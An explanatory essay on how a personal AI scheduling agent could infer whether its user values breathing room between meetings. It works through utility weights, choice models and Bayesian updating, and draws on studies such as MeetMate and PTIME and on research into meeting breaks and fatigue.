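# How a personal AI agent can learn what its user values: the case of breathing room in a schedule

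## What does it mean for an agent to learn that a user values breathing room?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person over time, for example by accepting, moving and declining meetings. Suppose one has to schedule four half-hour meetings in its user's day, starting at 9:00. If the meetings are back to back, they end at 11:00 and leave six free hours before the working day ends at 17:00. With a 15-minute gap after each of the first three, they end at 11:45 and leave 5.25 hours. An agent that aims only for the longest free stretch will always schedule the meetings back to back. Some users would like that, but others would gladly give up 45 minutes of free time later in the day to recover between meetings, and may never have told anyone.

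Agents that can make this mistake are already on the market. OpenAI launched a line of personal agents called dots in September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings first among their tasks and names Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark as competitors. Shivam explains in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* that such an agent takes an objective from the user, plans the steps and carries them out through connected services, and that it can use the person's preferences, schedule and earlier instructions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced access for Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, describes dots as assistants that "learn what matters to you". That phrase can have a fairly exact meaning for the four meetings, but stating it requires a few terms.

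### Preferences, values and slack

A preference is a person's ranking of options, such as a spaced day over a packed one. A value is a lasting concern that explains many preferences. Wanting time to recover between meetings is a value, and it might explain why a user likes a spaced morning, declines a call straight after a long workshop and asks colleagues to start at five past the hour. Slack, or "breathing room", is time that a person deliberately leaves free between commitments. An hour that nobody happened to book looks the same on a calendar but is not slack.

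An agent that has stored only the preference "spaced over packed, for four half-hour meetings from 9:00" can handle that one morning but has little guidance when six meetings arrive. If it has learned that the user values breathing room, it can apply that value to new days. The value also helps explain why a preference sometimes flips. In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) watched ten employees of a large technology company schedule meetings with MeetMate, an experimental chat assistant. One participant wanted a 15-minute break before a new meeting whenever it followed at least two hours of back-to-back meetings. When the researchers asked whether this was the person's usual practice, the participant said the break could be dropped if the run lasted only two hours and the rest of the day was free, or if one of the meetings required only listening. The packed morning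 in the example lasts exactly two hours and has nothing after it, so this person might choose it despite clearly caring about breaks. An agent that mistook that choice for indifference would schedule the next crowded afternoon without the breaks the person wants.

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, while a revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context. It describes explicit signals as often highly informative but sparse. If a user has never mentioned gaps, the agent has no stated preference about them to use, so it must infer the user's preference or ask about it. Both methods are called preference elicitation.

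### What a gap is worth

A utility function is a formula that gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. For the four meetings a very simple one will do:

U = (unbroken hours left) + w × (number of gaps)

The weight w is how much one gap is worth to this user, measured in hours of unbroken time. The packed day has no gaps, so its utility is 6 whatever w is. The spaced day has three gaps and a utility of 5.25 + 3w, which is greater than 6 when w is greater than 0.25. Each gap takes up a quarter of an hour, so the spaced day is better for anyone who values a gap more than that quarter-hour.

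| | Packed day | Spaced day |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings start at | 9:00, 9:30, 10:00, 10:30 | 9:00, 9:45, 10:30, 11:15 |
| Last meeting ends at | 11:00 | 11:45 |
| Unbroken hours until 17:00 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Gaps | 0 | 3 |
| U if w = 0.1 | 6 | 5.55 |
| U if w = 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| U if w = 0.5 | 6 | 6.75 |

The agent's task is to estimate w. Hardly any user could report this number, and it does not have to exist in anyone's head, because it summarizes how the person would trade one thing against another. For this morning, the agent only has to determine whether w is above or below 0.25. The threshold differs for other choices. If the gaps were five minutes long, the meetings would end at 11:15 and each gap would take a twelfth of an hour, so a user would only have to value such a short pause at more than about 0.08 to prefer having the gaps.

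People do seem to differ in whether they want gaps between meetings. Before building MeetMate, Lawless and colleagues ran a diary study in which 64 employees recorded their preferences while scheduling 114 real meetings over a week. One needed a break of at least five minutes between meetings. Another wanted meetings grouped into blocks of up to two hours, because meetings spread through the day broke up the time for focused work. The packed morning would suit the second person but not the first. The participants were volunteers from a single company, so we can't infer from the study how common either preference is, but these two people are enough to show that no default value of w suits everybody.

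*Calendar Assistants that Learn Preferences*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper that predates today's agents, describes a user who wants a new meeting at a good time and place but also wants to disturb existing meetings as little as possible. The user takes the action that best balances these aims, and the agent has to learn the user's "true preference" by observation.

The formula above is simpler than any real user's preferences. It counts every gap the same, so a day with one gap scores 5.75 + w, a day with two scores 5.5 + 2w, and the best day always has either all three gaps or none (when w is exactly 0.25, they tie). To describe someone who wants a single pause halfway through the morning, the formula would have to make the first gap worth more than the third. To describe the MeetMate participant with the two-hour rule, it would need a term for the length of an unbroken run of meetings.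 Each refinement makes the formula more accurate but gives the agent one more thing to learn.

### When the formula has no term for gaps

An agent can estimate w only if its formula contains w. Suppose the formula has only the first half, the unbroken hours left. The packed day then scores 6 and the spaced day 5.25 for every user, and no evidence can change that order because there is no weight to adjust. Worse, the agent may attribute the user's changes to the wrong preference. If the user keeps moving the 9:30 meeting to 9:45, an agent with weights for start times but none for gaps could conclude that the user dislikes starting at 9:30. That guess would fit the past changes but fail as soon as the meetings fell in the afternoon. So before the agent can estimate w, it has to find out that gaps matter at all.

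Lawless and colleagues saw this limit in the earlier calendar systems they reviewed. All of them required a fixed model of preferences, which users filled in either directly or through their behaviour. As an example of what such a model can miss, they give a user who realises that they want a 15-minute break only after seeing more than two hours of back-to-back meetings. In MeetMate the list of terms can grow. A language model turns each request in the chat into a short piece of code that returns 1 if a candidate time meets the request and 0 if it does not, and the system picks the time with the highest weighted sum. A user who types that they need a quarter of an hour free beforehand has added a term to the formula. (The weights come from a ranked list, so a higher-ranked request always outweighs those below it. In the formula for U, by contrast, enough gaps can make up for any loss of hours.)

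Writing the new term was fairly easy, even for GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Lawless and colleagues compared its code with versions by human developers and found that, when the code ran, 95.8% of the meeting times it marked as satisfying a request did satisfy it. Noticing that a term is missing is still hard, and MeetMate leaves that to the user.

Researchers can also set up a task in a way that leaves out gaps. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent faces overlapping invitations throughout a simulated year and has to work out its user's hidden priorities from earlier decisions. At each step it must accept exactly one invitation and cannot leave the slot free, so an agent could get a perfect score without learning anything about whether its user wants slack.

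### Three ways for the wish to go unstated

Users may have different reasons for not mentioning gaps in their schedules, and the reason affects what an agent can do. *AcCoRD* (2026), which introduces tests of how well agents work with users, observes that people may withhold their preferences, may have only partly formed them, or may not know of them until the interaction brings them out. For breathing room, it helps to distinguish a wish the user is aware of but has not mentioned, one the user would recognise on seeing a packed day, and one the user has not yet formed.

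The diary participant who liked two-hour blocks already knew about this preference. They called it "implicit knowledge about my preferences" and could state it in a sentence when answering the diary form's question about what information the calendar lacked. An agent can learn what a user like this wants by simply asking.

Asking users what they want can fail when they would recognise a preference but not state it. One of the ten people who tried MeetMate said throughout the session that they preferred the first time when all the required people were free. It emerged only at the end that they also "subconsciously" avoided filling their whole calendar. For example, they would not take a late-afternoon slot after starting work at seven. If an agent had asked this person for a general rule, they would have given a sincere answer that left out this important preference. Showing them a draft schedule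 for the actual day would be more likely to reveal it.

In the remaining case, the user has no preference yet to report or recognise. Someone who has just moved into a job full of video calls may have no view about gaps, in which case the agent has no settled w to estimate. *AcCoRD* uses "triggered preference" to mean one that forms only when the agent presents relevant information, and holds that direct questions cannot draw it out. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users construct preferences as well as elicit them.

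When a user who has never mentioned gaps sees a packed morning and asks for some, they may be recognising a wish they already had or forming a new one, and the two can look the same to an agent. An existing wish may have shaped the user's behaviour for years, as it did for the person who kept part of the calendar free without thinking about it, so the agent may find traces of it in old decisions. If the wish is new, there are no such traces, and the way the agent presents the two mornings may influence what the user comes to want.

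### What the agent can draw on

The agent can estimate w from four kinds of evidence, but it also needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how likely a person is to choose each option given their utility function. The first kind is past decisions, meaning the meetings that the user accepted, declined or placed at a particular time, such as a run of mornings with a free quarter-hour after every call. The second is corrections, the changes that the user makes to the agent's proposals. The scheduling agent in *DoubleAgents* (2025) condenses each such edit into a short statement, which it consults the next time it plans. The third is wider observation of what the user does or mentions outside the calendar. For example, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT goes through past chats in the background to build a user profile, a stored record of what the system treats as true of the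 user, which the user can review and correct. The fourth is the user's answers when the agent asks outright, either in general terms or about a particular day.

Current agents ask about the time around appointments. In October 2026 Seo Hyo-bin (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, asked a dot which days were free for lunch the following week. It listed the open slots and offered to check the locations of the appointments before and after lunch, to allow for travel. But an agent can calculate travel time from two addresses. Four video calls from the same desk require no travel, so an agent whose formula accounted for travel but not rest would schedule them back to back in one morning.

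## Why do people value gaps in the day and leave the wish unsaid?

People leave time between meetings for at least five reasons: in case a meeting runs over, to recover from the last one, to prepare for the next, to travel to it, and to keep some of the day under their own control. Different reasons can produce the same calendar, so if a user has always left 15 minutes between meetings in different buildings, an agent can't tell from those days whether the user needed the walk, the rest or both. On a day of video calls from one desk, a user who left the gaps for travel would probably rather give up three of them and have 45 more free minutes in the afternoon, while one who left them for rest would still want them.

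| Reason for a gap | Useful between four video calls at one desk? | What affects how much time the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overruns | Yes, if the calls tend to run late | How often, and by how much, meetings run over |
| Recovery | Yes, if the calls tire the user | How demanding the meetings are |
| Preparation | Only if the next call needs it | Whether the user can prepare earlier |
| Travel | No | The distance between locations |
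| Control | Sometimes | Who else can book the user's free time |

Some meetings take more preparation than a fifteen-minute gap beforehand allows. In the MeetMate diary study, Lawless and colleagues recorded one employee who asked for Tuesday or Wednesday of the following week because the group needed a day to prepare.

The wish for control is harder to identify. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2007), in *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at their own institute while designing PTIME, an early scheduling assistant. The interviewees had preferences about the calendar as a whole, such as how dense or fragmented it was and how many meetings a day contained. A wish for control could explain these preferences, but it does not necessarily favour gaps. The packed day leaves the user six uninterrupted hours to use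 freely, which is more than the spaced day leaves. Gaps add control mainly when colleagues book any long free stretch they find, because a quarter of an hour is too short for them to book.

### What overruns cost

Suppose each of the four back-to-back meetings has a 0.3 probability of running 10 minutes over, and nobody makes up lost time. Each meeting then adds an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes of delay to every later one. The second meeting starts 3 minutes late on average, the third 6 and the fourth 9, for a total of 18 minutes. With 15-minute gaps, every meeting starts on time.

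The gaps take 45 minutes from the unbroken afternoon to save those 18 minutes of lateness, so lateness alone justifies them only if a minute late is at least 2.5 times as bad for the user as a minute of unbroken time lost. Each gap saves an average of 6 minutes of lateness. If the two kinds of minute are equally bad, then w, the value of one gap in hours of unbroken time, is 0.1, which is less than the 0.25 hours the gap takes up. The ratio might easily be above 2.5 for someone who hosts calls with clients, but perhaps not for someone whose colleagues always join late.

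On the calendar, the gaps take 45 minutes from the free afternoon. In practice, overruns also cut into the afternoon, and they cut more from the packed day. That day ends at 11:12 on average, and the spaced day ends at 11:48 because only its last meeting's overrun spills into the afternoon. Counting overruns, the gaps take 36 minutes and the ratio falls to 2.

A user who cares only about punctuality may prefer a single 15-minute gap before the third meeting to three gaps. In the packed schedule, that meeting starts 10 minutes late with probability 0.42 and 20 minutes late with probability 0.09. The gap absorbs all of the shorter delay and 15 minutes of the longer one, or 5.55 minutes on average. Both remaining meetings benefit by that amount, so the gap removes 11.1 of the 18 minutes of expected lateness and takes a third of the calendar time that three gaps would. It is worth having if a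 minute of lateness is at least about 1.4 times as bad as losing a minute of unbroken time.

The same gap may also have to cover both overruns and rest. *Exploring virtual funding committee practices* describes online meetings of a British health-research funder that lasted two or three long days and often ran over, which cut into the scheduled breaks. In the example, an overrun would leave only 5 minutes of a 15-minute gap, so a user who wanted all 15 minutes for rest would not always get them. An agent needs a way to represent overruns before it can plan for them. Berry and colleagues considered scoring schedules on how well they would withstand meetings that ran long, but left this out of PTIME because the richer model would have been too hard for its scheduling engine to solve.

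### Do breaks help people recover?

In March 2021, Microsoft's Human Factors Lab ran an experiment close to the example of breathing room in a schedule. Fourteen volunteers wore electroencephalogram (EEG) caps, which record electrical activity in the brain, during four half-hour video meetings. On one Monday they took the meetings back to back, and on another they meditated with an app during 10-minute breaks between meetings. Half the group had the day with breaks first, and the other half had it second. Without breaks, the average level of beta waves, which the researchers associate with stress, rose over the two hours and jumped at the changeover between calls, while with breaks it stayed roughly level. Another brain-wave measure suggested that people were more engaged in the meetings on the day with breaks.

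Fourteen people is a small sample, and Microsoft's report includes no test statistics, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to chance. All the participants meditated, which made the results comparable but mixed the effect of a gap with the effect of meditation. A user who spends the gap answering email might not benefit. The brain-wave measurements also do not show whether any of the 14 would have given up part of a free afternoon for the breaks.

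Microsoft used the findings to promote Outlook settings that shorten meetings by 5, 10 or 15 minutes. If each of the four meetings lasts 25 minutes, they fit into the same two hours with five-minute pauses between them, so the pauses shorten the meetings instead of taking up more of the afternoon.

In 2021, there was little independent evidence about breaks between video calls. The review *On the stress potential of videoconferencing*, published that year, reports that its author knew of no tests of them. It still recommends them, partly because earlier experiments found that a 10-minute break from other computer work could reduce physical signs of stress, and partly because people with little time between calls reported more fatigue. Another review, *Videoconference Fatigue Coping Strategies*, reports that by 2023 breaks were the organisational remedy researchers named most often, though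 frequent recommendation is weak evidence that a remedy works.

Later peer-reviewed studies have more mixed findings. For *Why am I so exhausted?* (2022), Allen, Thiese and colleagues surveyed 195 full-time US employees in April 2020 about their last virtual meeting. Respondents took an average of 20 minutes to get back to work tasks, but their answers varied widely (the standard deviation was 23 minutes). They felt less need to recover after meetings they found satisfying, but the time they took to get back to work was almost unrelated to satisfaction. This is perhaps because, as Allen and colleagues point out, they could only report the time their schedules had allowed. They averaged fewer than four meetings a week, so a morning with four in a row was probably unusual for them.

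Video calls may also have become less tiring since the pandemic. In 2024 Nesher Shoshan and Wehrt (2025), in *"Zoom fatigue" revisited*, surveyed 125 people four times a day for ten days and collected data on 945 meetings. Video meetings were not associated with exhaustion, and those shorter than 44 minutes were less exhausting than other meetings. All four calls in the example would be shorter than that. The researchers suggest that people may have got used to video calls. Their results concern the meetings and not the time between them, so they do not show that gaps are useless. But a user who badly needed breaks in 2021 may need them less now.

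Part of the fatigue may have little to do with video. *Videoconference fatigue from a neurophysiological perspective* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which heart measurements suggested that people grew more tired as a lecture went on, whether they watched it on video or in the room, although the strain seemed lower in the room. In *When to Take a Break?* (2025), Krisam, Seitz and Knierim measured heart activity during remote meetings and found that the sense of overload varied from person to person. They recommend breaks that adapt to the individual. Nurmi and Pakarinen studied 44 knowledge workers in real meetings for *Virtual Meeting Fatigue*, and argue that virtual meetings may make people drowsy from too little stimulation instead of exhausting them. If so, some users might do better with a walk than a quiet rest.

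### When free time is worth less

An empty quarter of an hour can be unpleasant. *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* (Hsee, Yang and Wang, 2010) describes an experiment in which students had 15 minutes to fill between two surveys. They could hand in the first survey just outside the room and wait, or spend 12 to 15 minutes walking to a farther drop-off point and back. Chicago Booth Review's *Idle Trap* (2013) reports that 32% walked when both places offered the same chocolate, and 59% walked when the chocolates differed. Those who walked said they felt happier than those who waited. They may have been more cheerful to begin with, but in a second experiment the researchers assigned students to walk or wait, and the walkers were again happier.

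Jarrett (2010) reports in *We're happier when busy but our instinct is for idleness* that the first experiment had 98 students and that, in a variant, students could either sit idle for 15 minutes or take apart and rebuild a bracelet. Again, the busy ones reported feeling happier.

These gaps were as long as those in the example, but the students had only filled in a survey and had little to recover from, so the experiments are better evidence about waiting than about rest after a demanding meeting. Still, a user who isn't tired and can't do anything useful in 15 minutes might prefer a day without gaps even if the gaps had no other downside, in which case w would be negative for that user.

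Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, studied total daily free time. Among 13,639 working Americans, life satisfaction rose with free time up to about two hours a day and then levelled off, with no significant decline. In a survey of 21,736 Americans that included people without jobs, satisfaction rose up to about three and a half hours and then fell. Both relationships were very weak, and free time explained less than half a percent of the variation in life satisfaction.

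Sharif and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people imagined having a set amount of free time every day for at least six months. In one, participants rated their expected well-being at 5.52 out of 7 with 15 minutes a day, 6.00 with three and a half hours and 5.88 with seven hours. The small drop between three and a half and seven hours fell just short of statistical significance in the simplest analysis. In the other experiment, the same increase lowered the rating from 5.30 to 4.90 when people imagined wasting the time, but did not lower it when they imagined using the time productively.

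This evidence is about leisure, such as watching television, exercising and seeing friends, so it has little direct bearing on gaps between meetings. But it casts some doubt on the first half of the formula for U, which counts every unbroken hour as equally valuable. If a user values the sixth free hour less than the first, the 45 minutes that the gaps take away matter less than the formula implies. Evidence that people can have too much free time may therefore even favour the spaced day.

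### Why users do not mention it

Some users take breathing room for granted. Two MeetMate participants said that, by custom, 30-minute meetings in their organisation start five minutes late and last 25 minutes. People who follow such a custom have no reason to explain it to colleagues. An agent that sees meetings from 9:00 to 9:30 and from 9:30 to 10:00 would conclude that the user has no break between them, but everyone involved expects a five-minute one.

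Asking for a rest at work can also be awkward. *Make it the done thing*, a study of people working from home, found that they skipped breaks because of their workload, pressure they put on themselves and back-to-back online meetings. Some felt it was up to them to plan breaks or decline meetings over lunch. Participants thought gaps between meetings would be easier to take if they were generally expected. *Give me a break!*, a review of research on short breaks, notes that workers may feel pressure to keep going to avoid looking "lazy". Needing time to travel doesn't look lazy, so a user might give travel or preparation as the reason for a gap that is really for rest. The agent would then remove the gap on a day with no travel.

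Other users notice the wish only when they see a packed day. Even those who know what they want may not bother to tell a scheduling system, or the system may give them no way to do so. Berry and colleagues cite research showing that people are reluctant to describe their preferences fully unless it is easy and they see the benefit, or they have no choice. PTIME scored schedules on seven criteria: the time window, duration, conflicts with other meetings, location, participants, changes to existing meetings, and other people's preferences. None measured how full the calendar was, although interviewees had brought this up, so a user could have ranked all seven honestly without revealing a wish for breathing room.

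### What people asked of MeetMate

The participants in the diary study by Lawless and colleagues all worked in the United States and arranged their own meetings. Whenever they scheduled a meeting during the study week, they looked at the times an ordinary calendar tool suggested and wrote down up to five preferences in response. They recorded 211 preferences in total, and the meetings lasted 35 minutes on average.

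The researchers sorted these into seven kinds. More than half (54%) were about the day or time of day. The others concerned existing calendar entries, events outside the work calendar such as collecting a child, the new meeting's position relative to others, whose attendance mattered most, the meeting's length, and rooms. The researchers counted breaks under relative position, including one participant's need for at least five minutes between meetings, so the breakdown does not show how common breaks were. Some requests for a particular time may also have been requests for a break, since "not before 10:15" can mean "not straight after my ten o'clock".

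Ten of the participants then tried MeetMate in one-hour sessions, thinking aloud as they scheduled meetings for a fictional software company. The instructions for the first task included a 30-minute break before the meeting, so requests for a break in that task don't show what participants themselves wanted. Participants could bring in their own preferences in the last task and in an optional one that only three people completed.

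When participants judged a suggested time, they sometimes realised that they cared about something they had not mentioned. One had asked for a meeting the next day, but then chose to wait so that optional colleagues could come. Seven of the ten participants preferred several suggestions at once, and one of them explained that comparing imperfect options might reveal a compromise.

The participant who wanted a break after two hours of back-to-back meetings was using an invented calendar. Lawless and colleagues caution that people may express different preferences in such tasks than they would when scheduling real meetings.

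Once a user states a wish, MeetMate turns it into a scheduling constraint. Suppose a user has meetings at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00, and MeetMate suggests 10:30 for a fourth. If the user types that they need 15 minutes free before it, MeetMate adds that as a constraint.

1. A language model reads the message, the earlier chat and the current list of constraints. It can add a constraint, delete one, change its priority, reply to the user or generate a new suggestion. Here it adds one. A strong word such as "need" tends to put the constraint at the top of the list, while "if possible" puts it lower.
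2. The model then checks whether the system has the necessary data. The calendar's free and busy times are enough for this request.
3. Next it writes a short function, f(t), which returns 1 if the 15 minutes before time t are free and 0 if they are not. So f(10:30) = 0 and f(10:45) = 1.
4. The system suggests a time with the highest weighted sum of constraints, Σ wᵢfᵢ(t), so 10:45 beats 10:30 unless a more important constraint rules it out.

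Lawless and colleagues counted 14 errors in these steps during the user study, which used GPT-3. Six were faulty code. In one case, a rule meant to make a meeting start after 11:00 allowed only times before 11:00. Participants could not see the code, so they had to guess why a suggestion ignored their request.

Even correct code records only the gap, not the reason for it. MeetMate would write the same function for a user who needs to travel and one who needs to rest. It also has data only on when people are busy, not on what their meetings are about, so it could not drop the break after a meeting in which the user only had to listen. The constraint also applies only to the meeting being scheduled. Lawless and colleagues leave it to future work to carry preferences over to later sessions, so the user would have to ask for the gap again on the next crowded morning.

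## What can an agent learn from past scheduling decisions?

A user who chooses the spaced morning when both are available gives the agent some evidence that w, the value of one gap in hours of unbroken time, is above 0.25. A single choice is weak evidence because the user may have been in a hurry or gone along with a colleague's suggestion, but several months of choices can be much stronger. To estimate from these choices, an agent lists the options the user had, describes each by its features, assumes a choice model and updates its weights on those features.

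### From choices to an estimate

A calendar shows only what the user chose, so the agent has to reconstruct the choice set, meaning the options the user had at the time. In the example, these were the packed morning and the spaced one. If the other people on the calls had been free only until 11:00, the packed morning would have been the only option, and the user's acceptance of it would be no evidence of how much the user values gaps.

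The agent then describes each option by its features, the measurable properties that its utility function can use. The formula for U uses two features, the unbroken hours left and the number of gaps, so the packed day becomes (6, 0) and the spaced day becomes (5.25, 3). This description leaves out everything else about the two days, such as who is on the calls.

The choice model has to allow for inconsistency, since people sometimes pick the option they like less. A common assumption is the Boltzmann rule, under which better options are more likely but not certain:

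P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

The probability P(a) that the user picks option a is proportional to exp(βU(a)). Dividing by the sum of exp(βU(b)) over every option b in the choice set makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. Suppose the user chooses between two slots, and the one after a gap is worth 1 unit more to them than the one without. They pick the slot after a gap with probability 0.5 if β = 0, 0.73 if β = 1 and 0.95 if β = 3.

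These probabilities depend on the list of options. With two equally good slots without a gap instead of one, the user would pick the slot after the gap with probability 0.58 at β = 1. An agent that overlooked one of the two slots without a gap would expect 0.73, and would underestimate the value of the gap when the user picked the slot after it less often than that.

The agent can update its estimate of w by comparing a few candidate values. The spaced day's utility exceeds the packed day's by 3w − 0.75, so the agent can calculate the probability of the user choosing the spaced day under each candidate. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its belief in each candidate by the probability of the user's actual choice under that candidate and rescaling the beliefs so that they add up to 1. The table shows the result for three candidates that the agent first considers equally likely, after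 five mornings on which the user always chose the spaced day.

| Candidate w | Chance of choosing the spaced day, β = 1 | Belief after five choices, β = 1 | Chance of choosing the spaced day, β = 3 | Belief after five choices, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.21 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

After the same five mornings, the agent is 78% or 95% sure that w = 0.5, depending on the β it assumes. The assumed β can also change the estimate of w. Suppose the user chooses the spaced day on four mornings out of five over a long period. The best-fitting value of w is then 0.71 if β = 1 and 0.40 if β = 3. Both are above 0.25, so the difference doesn't affect the decision for this morning. But on a day when each gap would take away half an hour of unbroken time, an agent with the first estimate would keep the gaps and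 one with the second would remove them. Choices with different trade-offs help the agent estimate w and β separately, though there are limits to what any record of choices can show.

### Early assistants

Calendar Apprentice, an assistant that Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in 1994, learned in this general way. It predicted a new meeting's length, location, day and time, and its user could accept or replace each suggestion. It learned several thousand rules over roughly five user-years. Berry and colleagues place it among systems that learned preferences without doing much reasoning to find good schedules. Its four predictions all concerned a single meeting. If a user always takes the first free slot, an agent can get all four right without learning whether the user would like a pause before the meeting.

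An agent can hold a single set of weights, rather than a list of candidate values, and adjust the weights after each choice. *Learning User Evaluation Functions for Adaptive Scheduling Assistance* describes Inca, a 1999 assistant for people scheduling the response to a crisis. Inca scored schedules with a weighted sum of features and used a perceptron-type rule to look for weights that ranked pairs of schedules as the user did. The standard form of such a rule changes the weights only when they fail to rank the pair correctly. It then subtracts the rejected option's features from the chosen option's and adds a small multiple of the difference to the weights.

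For the four meetings, suppose the agent starts with a weight of 1 for each unbroken hour and 0.1 for each gap. The packed day scores 6 and the spaced day 5.55, but the user chooses the spaced day, which has 0.75 fewer unbroken hours and three more gaps. If the multiple is 0.1, the weight for hours falls to 0.925 and the weight for gaps rises to 0.4. The spaced day now scores 6.06 and the packed day 5.55, so the agent ranks them as the user did. The agent now values a gap at 0.43 hours, up from 0.1, which is a large change after one morning. With a multiple of 0.01, the agent would need five such choices before it ranked the spaced day first, but a single untypical choice would distort the weights less.

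PLIANT, from 2005, learned from the schedules that users picked from a list of suggestions. It was the first preference learner for PTIME, the scheduling assistant that Berry and colleagues later extended. They describe its model as a weighted sum of features such as a meeting's start and end times. PLIANT used a support vector machine to look for weights that ranked the user's pick above the others on the list by as wide a margin as possible. One pick from a list of ten therefore gives nine comparisons without extra work from the user.

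PLIANT also needs a way to choose which schedules to list. The most useful list for the user contains the schedules the agent already rates highest, but these may be so alike that the user's pick reveals little. If all ten suggestions are packed mornings, the pick can't show whether the user wants gaps. Replacing the tenth with a morning that has gaps lets the user show that preference, but removes a suggestion that might have suited them better. Choosing examples for what the learner would gain from them is called active learning, and PLIANT's experiments compared several strategies for balancing that gain against the user's immediate benefit.

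### PTIME's preference model

PLIANT's model suited requests that left plenty of possible times, but Berry and colleagues wanted PTIME to help when no time satisfied everyone. In their example, Alice asks for 90 minutes with Bob and Chris on Tuesday afternoon, but the three have no such period free. Alice would rather meet for the full 90 minutes that morning, while other people would prefer a shorter meeting in the afternoon. Start and end times alone can't explain such differences, and a weighted sum can't represent how one consideration changes the importance of another.

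The people Berry and colleagues interviewed named broadly the same considerations, including a meeting's importance, its urgency, their relationship to the host and how often the group had already rescheduled it, but they weighted them considerably differently. The researchers derived PTIME's seven criteria from these considerations and earlier research. Each criterion measures how far a schedule satisfies one concern.

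PTIME combines the seven scores with a Choquet integral, a formula that can include interactions between criteria. Berry and colleagues used a version limited to pairs:

F = Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ min(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the schedule's score on criterion i, and aᵢ is the importance of that criterion. The second sum runs over all pairs of criteria. A positive aᵢⱼ rewards schedules that do reasonably well on both criteria in a pair, while a negative one means that doing well on one can largely substitute for doing well on the other. Seven criteria need 7 importance coefficients and 21 pair coefficients, 28 in total. Allowing interactions among any number of criteria would have required up to 2⁷ = 128.

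For example, giving Alice's meeting the full 90 minutes on Tuesday morning might score 1 for duration and 0.2 for time window, while a compromise that is slightly short and slightly early might score 0.6 for each.

| Importance of each criterion | Interaction | Full length, wrong half of the day | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

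Alice's stated choice fits the last row best. Such interactions would also be useful for breathing room. Some people want a gap mainly after a long meeting, and a pair of criteria for gaps and meeting length could capture that. PTIME had a criterion for duration but none for gaps.

The 28 coefficients came from two sources. At the start, the user sorted the criteria into four groups by importance, and PTIME converted the arrangement into numbers, dropping statements that contradicted each other. A user who skipped this step got equal weights and no interactions. After that, PTIME learned a second set of weights from the user's picks, and it scored schedules with a mixture of both:

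F′ = α × (score with the stated weights) + (1 − α) × (score with the learned weights)

PTIME reduced α over time, so the user's choices gradually counted for more than the initial answers. This is a sensible way to combine stated and revealed preferences, but both sets of weights apply to the same seven criteria. PTIME therefore could not discover a wish for gaps from either the user's choices or the initial answers.

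The seven criteria leave out the density of the calendar, which interviewees had mentioned, and stability, which is how well a schedule holds up when meetings run long or new ones arrive. PTIME's solver, the part that searched for schedules, scored each schedule by combining separate scores for individual constraints, such as the permitted length of a meeting. Berry and colleagues dropped stability because it depends on the entire schedule. A density criterion would probably have had the same problem, because a day's density depends on all its meetings together.

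Computing power is no longer an obstacle for one small calendar. If meetings can start every quarter hour between 9:00 and 17:00, there are 20,475 ways to place four half-hour meetings in a fixed order without overlaps. An ordinary laptop can count the gaps in all of them in well under a second. The search becomes harder when the agent must fit around many people's calendars and may move their existing meetings, as PTIME could.

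### No amount of data teaches a weight for a missing feature

Suppose a user chooses the spaced day on 100 mornings in a row and the agent's only feature is the number of unbroken hours. The agent has plenty of consistent data, but its conclusion depends on which numbers it can adjust.

If the agent can give the length of free stretches either a positive or a negative weight, it will make the weight negative. The user keeps choosing 5.25 hours over 6, and the formula can only explain this as a dislike of long free stretches. The next time the agent has to place one meeting in an empty day, it will put the meeting in the middle, where it breaks up the free time most. This fragments the day without helping the user, who wanted time to recover between calls and has only one meeting that day.

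If the weight cannot fall below zero, as with PTIME's importance coefficients, the best fit is zero. The agent then treats the user as indifferent to free time and each of the 100 choices as a coin toss. If the weight is fixed at 1 and the agent can adjust only β, it sets β to zero and also treats the choices as random.

Another 100 mornings would make any of these agents more confident in its mistaken conclusion. The two agents whose models treat each choice as a coin toss could notice that something was wrong, because the chance of 100 tosses all landing on one specified side is less than one in 10³⁰. This check can show that the model fits badly, but not that the missing feature is gaps. It would not warn the agent with the negative weight, whose model predicts all 100 choices correctly. That agent's error would show only on a different kind of day, such as the one with a single meeting.

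Simpler models can fail to distinguish schedules that the user sees as different, but adding every possible feature is not a complete solution. Berry and colleagues point out that more expressive models take more effort to fill in, need more training data and tend to overfit, treating accidents in past choices as preferences. A scheduling assistant that has 28 coefficients to learn and perhaps a few meetings to arrange each week can run short of data long before it has included every plausible feature.

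### What PTIME's evaluations found

Users can be satisfied with an assistant that has learned little about them. In Berry and colleagues' initial evaluation, people found PTIME's suggestions reasonable from the first use and trusted it more over time. But the preferences users had entered correlated only weakly with their "true" ones, and the researchers could not show that a model built from a user's answers was better than one filled in at random. The learning algorithm found the right weights in artificial tests with consistent feedback, but there was too little data from real users to tell whether it did so in practice.

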